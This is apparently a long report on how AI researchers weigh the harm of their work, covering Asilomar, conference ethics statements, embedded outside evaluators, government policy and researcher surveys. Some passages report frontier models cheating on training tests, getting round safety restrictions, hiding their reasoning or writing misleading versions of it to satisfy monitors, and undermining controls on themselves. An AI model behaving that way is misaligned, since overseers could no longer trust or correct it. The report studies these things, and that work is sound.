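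The pause seems to have held. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. They concluded that most of the work could resume if precautions matched the risk. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines along these lines for the research it funded.

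Berg and his colleagues had several advantages that AI researchers lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many depended on the same funder, which could withhold their grants. Little money was at stake, since Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, wasn't founded until 1976. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, pay for their own research and have investors who expect a return.

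Asilomar also left part of the decision in researchers' hands. Scientists chose the agenda, and they excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Ordinary citizens had more influence in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976, the city council halted some recombinant DNA research and appointed a panel of residents without expertise in the field. The panel questioned scientists for months and then recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, and the council accepted. The episode is modest evidence that laypeople can judge a technical risk sensibly if they have enough time and access to experts.

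### Conferences and universities

Machine learning's best-known experiment of this kind was much weaker. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Redmon said he had given up computer vision during a discussion of this rule. Authors who foresaw no consequences for society could say so. Reviewers could flag papers that troubled them. Of more than 9,000 submissions, the organisers sent 13 for a separate ethical review and rejected four on ethical grounds.

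*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines 300 of the statements. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were and how much attention they gave to harms. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022), which collects the statements from all the accepted papers, concludes that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives.

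By 2021 NeurIPS no longer required authors to discuss negative impacts. It encouraged them to do so and gave them a checklist, while keeping the power to reject papers on ethical grounds. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu et al., 2022) examined 231 statements from that year and found that some authors wrote as if they had little power over the consequences of their work. Conference review also happens after the research is finished, and although a conference can refuse to publish a dangerous method, it can't stop the author from posting it online.

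*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes how a group at Stanford arranged for the risks of AI projects to be reviewed before the research began. Researchers applying to a large AI grant programme at the university had to write down their project's risks to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines read these statements and discussed any concerns with the researchers. Nobody received money until they had completed the process.

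The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, failure to include affected people in the research plan, dual use, and unrepresentative data. After the first year, all the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Researchers may also have answered favorably because the process controlled their funding. Still, a panel that changes even a third of projects before they start does more than most impact statements could.

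The panel was meant more to improve projects than to veto them, and its power came entirely from the grant. A Stanford professor with other funding could go ahead without its approval, and an engineer at a frontier company would never go before it.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 two frontier companies gave outsiders internal access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, the organisation Benton was joining, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

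OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo may also disclose the limits on its work, which is important because readers of a reassuring report need to know what the evaluators couldn't look at. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

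There is a strong case for having outside evaluators work inside the company. They used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in saying so, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

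OpenAI's scheme is narrower than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but he praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

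The main weakness of outside assessment is that the company chooses its assessors and can decline to invite them back. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, who works for a regulator that can fine the bank or close it. The assessors' main power is to publish what they find, which may be enough to embarrass a company into fixing a fault. Publication also gives employees who have doubts an informed outside opinion to compare with their employer's. But the company still decides whether to train or release a model.

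### Whether a government would want to stop

Only a government could give such outsiders legal powers, and the American government has shown little interest in slowing AI down. In early September, Treasury Secretary Bessent said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't pause either (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). A few days later, Trump called the companies' fears "a hoax" and told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which put him at odds even with China's leader, Xi Jinping (Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026)).

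A government may also want the capability that worries the researcher. Hacking is useful to intelligence agencies, and General Groves, whose dinner conversation disturbed Rotblat, was a public official. The Soviet Union was secretly starting to use genetic engineering to make better biological weapons while the scientists at Asilomar were discussing how to contain altered bacteria. It had signed a treaty banning such weapons three years earlier.

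A regulator may not be independent either. In November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* reported that officials at the government's centre for AI standards, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, had begun answering informally to a White House office. A researcher who deferred to the centre's judgment might in practice be deferring to a president who had already decided that the danger was a hoax.

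Supporters of a public authority can reply that governments sometimes give up things they want. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Congress has also separated promotion from regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress broke it up and gave the safety work to a new agency. And a government that wants a dangerous capability can usually buy it from the companies anyway, so leaving the decision to them doesn't stop the government from getting it.

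According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the United States and China have also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. Neither side has committed to slowing down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The signatories asked for much more in July, but an agreement to slow down would need a channel like this.

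### Rules that arrive too late

The NIH guidelines came almost two years after the biologists' letter. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. If he is even roughly right, an authority that takes as long as the NIH did will act too late. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI, and Garekar found little sign in September that it was about to.

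In June 2026 the White House blocked two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law, since no law on AI safety applied. A government can therefore stop a company very quickly, but a researcher could not have worked out beforehand which models it would block. The administration also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but didn't publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so researchers without access to it can't use it as a standard.

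When she signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, gave the best answer to the complaint that governments move too slowly. She thought a deliberate slowdown might never be necessary, but that nobody could safely develop the means for one during a crisis. So the slowness of governments is a reason to begin early. Regulators can also revise detailed rules without a new law, as the NIH did when it relaxed its guidelines within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened.

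The biologists had a further answer to delay. They stopped the experiments they were worried about first, and waited for the rules afterwards.

### Asking for a rule while carrying on

Most of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* went back to work. Researchers who say that the decision belongs to a public authority, when no such authority exists, have promised to obey it but don't yet have to do anything. The promise can still make them feel that the problem is being handled. Bandura describes shifting responsibility for one's actions to an authority as a form of moral disengagement, and these researchers may be shifting it to an authority they have only imagined.

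Companies have the same temptation and more money to act on it. In a post on X quoted by Axios, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, complained that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Outsiders have good reason to doubt a company's endorsement of an international brake in July if the company also opposes a state audit.

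The usual defence is that people can want a rule for everyone without being willing to follow it alone. Someone who votes for higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for paying only what the law requires, since one person's extra payment would make no noticeable difference to public services. Similarly, a company in a prisoner's dilemma that holds back alone gets the worst result, and the race continues. Leo Gao of OpenAI made this argument when he signed, writing that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally and that survival therefore depended on coordination.

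The comparison with taxes is weaker for an individual researcher than for a company. A researcher who makes models more capable adds to the danger that the rule is meant to control, whereas a taxpayer who pays the minimum doesn't make the problem worse. Geoff Penington, another signatory at OpenAI, wrote that "I used to wish it was easier to find big training wins", and that now he rather wished it was harder. He could slow the search for those wins a little by working on something else.

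Researchers who sincerely want an authority to make this decision can act before one exists. They can support particular bills, including ones their employer opposes. They can also make a conditional promise, for example to stop work on automated AI research if colleagues at two rival companies do the same. That way nobody has to sacrifice a career by stopping alone, and the condition is definite enough for colleagues to tell whether someone has kept the promise.

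## What researchers say they believe about the harm of AI work

Researchers who expect AI to do little harm have no reason to resign over it, and don't need to excuse their work by saying that somebody else would do it. Surveys of how much harm researchers expect seem to contradict each other. In one, about 3% of researchers name existential risk as their main worry. In another, the typical researcher puts the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5%.

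### The worry that comes first

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers. They emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% came from people at universities and research organisations, and the rest from people in industry and government. People answered in June and July 2024, two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the paper appeared in March 2026.

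One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, sometimes placing one answer in two or three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Fewer people worried most about existential risk (3.4%) than about hype (5.1%).

The 3.4% depends on how the team categorized the answers. It counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, the four together come to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. But a fair comparison would also merge the other related categories, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting,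 explains the process in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement, and says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

The question also records only each person's first choice, so the low scores for bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%) don't show that researchers think those issues are unimportant. The extinction result is good evidence that the field as a whole is not preoccupied with extinction, but much weaker evidence that researchers consider it unlikely.

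87% of respondents said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two are about equal. Only 9% said the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Because the 87% combines two answers, it doesn't show that most respondents think AI does more good than harm. If everyone answered the question, the 9% represents about 380 people, nearly all of whom work on AI in some way. Some of them may be studying the risks, so they aren't necessarily acting against their beliefs.

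Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who had expected researchers to shift responsibility to users. But a respondent could easily read "the people who create AI systems" to mean a company or another team, and agree without accepting any personal blame.

### Putting a number on catastrophe

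The 5% figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term future of AI. In one version of the question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

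O'Donovan and colleagues object to this question. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are, and they point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. They are right that expertise in training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting the fate of humanity. But even a poor forecast can matter to what the person who believes it should do. An engineer who sincerely believes there is a 5% chance of disaster has to decide whether to keep contributing to it, whether or not the 5% is accurate.

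The two results are compatible. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and were certain that AI will spread misinformation, they might all name misinformation as their biggest worry. None would then name extinction, although their median estimate of its probability would be 5%. Most people worry about what they can see happening, and a small chance of something enormous is easy to ignore.

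A researcher who weighed the two harms by expected deaths might rank them differently, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths. Neither survey asked respondents to make this calculation.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, then asked people how far they agreed with nine statements.

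About 77% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", and 42% that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that researchers should take a risk seriously and that newspapers exaggerate it, so agreeing with the first statement commits a person to very little.

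According to Field, people who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that the risks are overstated and that anyone can switch off a misbehaving system, while people who see future AI as an agent with drives of its own tend to think the opposite. The first group was also less familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that self-preservation would be useful to systems with very different goals. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing such arguments.

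This is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, and it could easily run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, in some cases an argument for taking the dangers of AI seriously, and it changed their views very little. A few paragraphs can't replace a literature, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, they might have done more. (The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning.)

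Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing methods could produce AGI. A researcher who doubted this could work on language models without feeling guilty, believing that a dangerous system would require a discovery nobody had made. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures, so fewer researchers may find this belief reassuring now.

### Misuse, publication and trust

Older surveys asked less about extinction and more about the choices researchers make when they publish or release their work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a September and October 2019 survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 completed at least part of the survey.

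Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should review work before publication when it has some chance of doing harm, although only 20% agreed strongly. The proposal was fairly mild because it called for a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, which institutions could hold without giving anyone the power to stop a paper.

About 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Someone who has built a system that could write spam can therefore describe the methods and withhold the model. This helps much less when an engineer has found a cheaper way to train dangerous models, because the description itself is dangerous.

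The same survey asked researchers how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and international research organisations scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, less than half the score it got from the American public. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than most other companies. A researcher in 2019 who wanted someone else to make the decision would probably have preferred a scientific body to a government, though scientific bodies had very little power over AI.

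*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, when language models had already improved a great deal but ChatGPT was still some months away. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

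Michael and colleagues asked whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that "can easily be used in harmful ways". Of those who took a side, 59% said yes, including 74% of women and 53% of men. Michael and colleagues admit that the statement is vague. People may disagree about what counts as easy, and it isn't clear whether the statement covers a researcher who builds such a system but keeps it inside a company. Most of those who took a side therefore accepted some responsibility for misuse by others, but their answers don't establish how much risk they consider too much.

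In the survey, 87% of respondents expected their field's future research to do more good than harm, and respondents underestimated by more than 15 percentage points how many of their colleagues shared this view. Yet 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 23% held both views.

Michael and colleagues suggest that these people may expect the benefits to outweigh the danger, which is roughly Bostrom's position. A simpler explanation is that "plausible" can mean anything from a one-in-a-thousand chance to an even chance. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too high a threshold and said they would have agreed with a milder statement, so the 36% figure may understate how many expected serious harm. Only 41% thought that governments should regulate the development and use of language systems.

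*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports the results of an October 2024 survey, which put open questions to a mailing list of 400 to 500 people who work on software that writes text. Only 23 replied. They listed fake news, scams, impersonation, lost livelihoods and energy use, among other harms. None of the harms it reports involves a system escaping human control, though many people in this field build simple rule-based programs that couldn't do so.

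The survey also asked whether any topics seemingly within the field are ethically or legally out of bounds. Seven people said yes. Their examples included military applications, persuasive text for manipulation, and encouraging people to form one-sided attachments to AI companions. Van Miltenburg thinks there can be good reasons to study every topic they listed, so even these seven hadn't identified a clear limit. Two others saw little point in the exercise. One called the question about negative effects "ridiculous" and compared language technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink.

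The survey had 23 replies, too few to show how common any of these opinions is. The hammer comparison, which plenty of researchers use, works for a tool whose worst use is limited and familiar, but it works badly for a model that can find flaws in thousands of computer networks at once. The person who makes such a model also knows much more about what it can do than most of the people it might hurt.

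### Inside the frontier companies

Coxon says that many of his former colleagues fear a catastrophe, but researchers in the surveys mostly have other concerns. The surveys also don't show that people in industry are more worried than academics. Karanam reports that about 3% of each group named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, though at most 18 people in industry answered.

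"Industry" is too broad a category to show what people training frontier models believe. It also includes people who use machine learning to detect credit card fraud or recommend films, and there are far more of them. Surveys rarely reach people who train frontier models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on 272 experts in AI risk, and of the 227 whose type of employer it lists, only nine worked at a frontier company. Surveys that find people through their papers may also miss staff whose employers keep results secret. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers to become harder to hear from as more of the work moves into companies.

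The public has therefore learned what people at these companies believe mainly from individuals who chose to speak. Hubinger, for example, estimates the risk of extinction at above 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts it at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

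In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

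Her sources gave two technical reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating, sometimes by getting round safety restrictions. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

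The article is not a survey, and "many" could mean fifty people or a thousand. Some of the sources work outside the companies, and employees who talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than those who don't. But the companies' replies made the story more believable. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Six days later Anthropic announced its pause on releasing new advanced models. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of their staff share the worry, but it clearly reached the people in charge.

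An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may still be willing to build the next one. The companies are discussing whether to keep their strongest models for internal use. That would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but it would do little to reassure an employee who fears recursive self-improvement, since a company could still use the models to do AI research. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

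If frontier staff really are more worried than other researchers, one possible reason is that they have seen stronger models than anyone else. Another is that people who already believed AI would become extremely powerful were keener to join companies that are trying to build it. Consistent with the second explanation, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, and 1% of those who didn't, named existential risk or alignment as their main worry.

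The source of these fears matters to an outsider deciding how much weight to give them. If staff became afraid because of what they saw in the laboratory, their fear is evidence about the models, but if they were already afraid when they arrived, it mostly shows whom the companies hire. A survey that asked new employees to estimate the risk, and asked them again a year later, could help distinguish between these explanations.

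Opinion may also have shifted everywhere since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher might want a slowdown to protect jobs or to limit the power of a few companies, so this result doesn't conflict with the 3% from 2024. It also can't show how far opinion has moved, because the earlier surveys used different questions or different kinds of respondents.

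### Who answers

Most researchers who receive these surveys do not answer them. The table gives the number of people each team contacted or, for Michael and colleagues, the number who were eligible.

| Survey | When people answered | Contacted or eligible | Responses used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 3,030 | 524 | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
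| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| van Miltenburg | October 2024 | 400–500 | 23 | about 5% |
| Field | published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

(O'Donovan and colleagues give their own response rate as 7.6%, but that matches the 7,595 people who started the survey.)

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about AI, and 10% of the worried ones answer a survey compared with 5% of the others. The respondents will be 10 worried people and 45 others, so the survey will show that 18% of researchers are worried when the true figure is 10%. Contacting ten times as many people would produce the same 18%. The size of the O'Donovan survey therefore reduces random error but not this kind of bias.

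The error could go in either direction, because worried people may welcome a chance to say so or may avoid putting their fears in writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests how much the choice of respondents can matter. Before the event began, an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The two-year gap and the change in wording may explain part of the difference, but the audience was also not a random sample, since its members had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI risk.

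Some teams checked who had answered their surveys. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had less influential publication records, though they saw no sign of serious bias. Michael and colleagues found that 58% of their respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and that 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. These checks can't show whether non-respondents were more or less worried than respondents.

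Public statements have a different problem, because the speaker's employer and colleagues can read them. If Coxon is right that senior people express more fear in private than to the press, their public statements understate how worried they are. An anonymous survey of frontier staff would avoid this problem if the staff believed it was anonymous and their employers let them take part.

### Questions about a researcher's own work

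Nearly all of these surveys ask about AI in general or about what other researchers ought to do, so the answers reveal little about whether people think their own work is harmful. A researcher who builds tools for reading X-rays may have no reason to change jobs even if they put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 20%, while a pretraining engineer at a frontier company who puts it at 1% may be adding much more to the danger.

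The surveys don't ask respondents to estimate the net harm of their current project, how much of it someone else would do if they stopped, or what evidence would persuade them to stop. So nobody knows how many researchers are in the position Coxon described, doing work they expect to contribute to a disaster.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports an open online survey of natural language processing researchers about dual use, run between April and June 2022. It defines dual use narrowly, as the deliberate, harmful reuse of work that its creators did not intend to be harmful. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 finished. Among those 48, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their own research, but only 46% said they thought about it often or always.

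When asked how they prevented misuse of their work, 31.8% of respondents, the largest group, said they took no steps. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, which is a very limited form of refusal. One described looking for "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". This approach is reasonable, but Kaffee and colleagues point out that respondents didn't explain how they recognised a safe task. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institutions.

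People who finish a survey about dual use are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues are, so the share of all language researchers who took no precautions in 2022 was, if anything, higher than 31.8%. Respondents tended to consider misuse more while planning a project or writing it up than after submitting the paper, even though by then they knew much better what they had made.

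What people say they would do is even harder to interpret. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. The team asked opponents how they would react if their own organisation took up the work. As a share of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak to the media or post about it online.

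The survey counts resigning and threatening to resign together, but an employee who only threatens to leave may get what they want and keep their salary. The question was also hypothetical, which makes it easier to say one would do either. When Google employees faced a real decision by their employer in 2018, over Project Maven, more than 3,000 signed a petition and far fewer resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract, so the others did not have to decide whether to resign over a renewal.

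## Whose judgement researchers follow in practice

Surveys can record that a researcher is worried, but they rarely show who decides what happens next. Interviews and workplace studies provide more evidence of this because participants describe particular projects, including who raised a problem and who had the last word. Few of these studies deal with dangerous capabilities, and most concern ordinary products such as hospital software, advertising systems and surveillance tools. The people who built those products still had to decide whether to rely on their employer's judgement, their colleagues' or their own.

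### What would count as evidence

Deferring to someone's judgement is different from obeying them. Suppose an engineer thinks a project is dangerous but continues because her manager insists and she needs the job. She has obeyed without deferring, because she hasn't changed her mind. If she instead decides that the project must be safe because the company's safety team approved it, she has deferred by letting the team's judgement replace her own. One way to tell is to ask whether she would start to worry only if the team withdrew its approval.

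A student who drops an idea because a supervisor dislikes it may be deferring to a peer, and so may a new employee who stops worrying because experienced colleagues seem calm. People follow their own judgement when they act on a view that those around them don't share, for example by refusing a task, changing a design or leaving. They also do so when they go ahead with work that everyone else considers reckless, so independence isn't always a good sign. Sometimes nobody thinks to ask whether the work should be done.

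### Moral disengagement

According to Bandura, people can morally disengage without giving up their standards if they see the act in a way that makes those standards seem not to apply.

People can avoid feeling responsible for harm by treating the decision as a superior's, as when an engineer switches off a safety check because a manager told him to and thinks of it as the manager's decision. They can also spread responsibility across a group. If three hundred people contribute to a training run and the resulting model is good at breaking into networks, the person who cleaned the data and the person who scheduled the computers may both feel that they didn't build a hacking tool. A third way is to minimise the consequences, as when a researcher publishes a method for finding software flaws and calls it a prototype that no criminal would bother with.

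Any of these thoughts may be correct. The manager may have checked the risks carefully, and the prototype may be useless to criminals. The thought becomes moral disengagement when the person uses it to stop examining the risks. This is hard to study through interviews because someone who hears only the excuse can't tell whether the speaker examined the risks first.

### Developers of health-care AI

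In *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) studied people who build predictive software for American health care, such as tools that flag patients who may have a particular condition. They contacted 76 developers and interviewed 40 of them for an hour each, recruiting between July 2019 and July 2020. Most worked for health-care software companies, and 16 were senior managers. The interviewers asked about harms, benefits and regulation, but not directly about responsibility.

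Many of the developers brought it up anyway. Some described a harm and then distanced themselves from it, in ways that Nichol and colleagues sorted into eight types.

| What the statement plays down | Type | What one developer argued |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | No difference | Leaked financial data can ruin a life more easily than leaked health data |
| Risk | Status quo is worse | A person deciding on gut feeling is scarier than a computer |
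| Risk | Risks justified by benefits | Machine learning has hurt disadvantaged people, but it can do a great deal for medicine |
| Risk | Not in my AI | Bias may matter more for other technologies, such as medical devices |
| Responsibility | Machine learning doesn't make decisions | The software only points, and the clinician decides |
| Responsibility | Off-label use | Harm depends on the users' motives |
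| Responsibility | Not my job | The developer is not a health economist |
| Responsibility | Regulation prevents harms | Federal law already stops this from happening |

In each of the four statements about responsibility, the speaker leaves the problem to somebody else: a clinician, a user, a colleague with different training or the government. The clearest example is the developer who relied on federal law. The team had raised a worry with the company and discussed it, and they were "sort of okay" with continuing because there were laws against the harm. That may have been reasonable if the law was clear and enforced.

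Other developers accepted responsibility. One explained that a data scientist who builds software to judge insurance claims must choose between wrongly rejecting more claims and wrongly paying more. Colleagues on the business side don't understand the setting that controls this, so "it's up to you to use your own judgment", and this developer preferred to wrongly pay more claims. An employer that doesn't know about such a choice can't easily overrule it.

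Nichol and colleagues found almost no overlap between the developers who distanced themselves from harm and those who accepted responsibility. But the developer who was reassured by federal law also said they probably wouldn't work at the company if they didn't expect patients to benefit. A person can have a firm limit on what they will do and still let someone else decide whether a particular project crosses it.

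Few of the developers who recognised a moral problem described doing anything about it. One had steered another team away from predictions based on cost, which can be misleading or slightly harmful to patients. Another said that "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do". Nichol and colleagues suggest that developers may not know how to act or may feel unable to. They say the statements resemble Bandura's psychological mechanism, but do not claim that it was at work. They do not count the developers in each group, so the study is better evidence of how people reason than of how common that reasoning is.

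### Academics who expect somebody else to check

University researchers have more freedom than company staff to choose their projects, so one might expect them to rely more on their own judgement. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities for *That's important, but*. Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Nine of the 20 worked mainly on AI. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had worked on a project that had some.

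None of the researchers routinely looked for such consequences in their research. They considered the subject when a grant application or a conference required a statement, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and another four said they spent none.

Several researchers relied on their university's ethics board. One was confident that the board removed most foreseeable harms, although American boards review risks to the people in a study, not the long-range effects of its findings. Doctoral students also relied on their advisers. One assumed that advisers already knew the likely consequences because of their long experience in the field, while some senior researchers thought students were well prepared because they now take ethics courses. This could diffuse responsibility, with an adviser and a student each believing that the other had dealt with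 the problem.

Relying on an adviser can work well if the adviser has thought about the harm research could do. One student's adviser rejected a research idea because it could have harmful uses. But a newly appointed professor told Do and colleagues that he felt "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it".

Some participants thought they didn't need to consider negative consequences if their intentions were good. A professor of natural language processing said that worrying about them didn't make sense because her research was designed to reduce an existing problem. A safety researcher could easily reason the same way about a training method that also makes models more capable. Another participant came close to deferring to a funder. This participant had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people, and had come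 to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

Researchers' next paper was the main thing competing for their attention. Participants described pressure to publish quickly, and one professor said that AI researchers could start a project and have a paper written within three months. Colleagues sometimes raised concerns in laboratory meetings, but only by chance. One student changed research topics after strangers on Reddit pointed out something she hadn't thought of, although her colleagues had presumably known about the project for much longer.

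Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of this is. Still, the participants all did applied research that the public might use, and they had agreed to talk about unintended consequences, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. If they waited for a form or a complaint before considering those consequences, others probably do too.

### Engineers whose managers overrule them

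Software engineers in companies often have ethical concerns about their work but find they lack the authority to act on them. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software workers between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of them, asking about any ethical concern they had ever had with a system they were asked to work on. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

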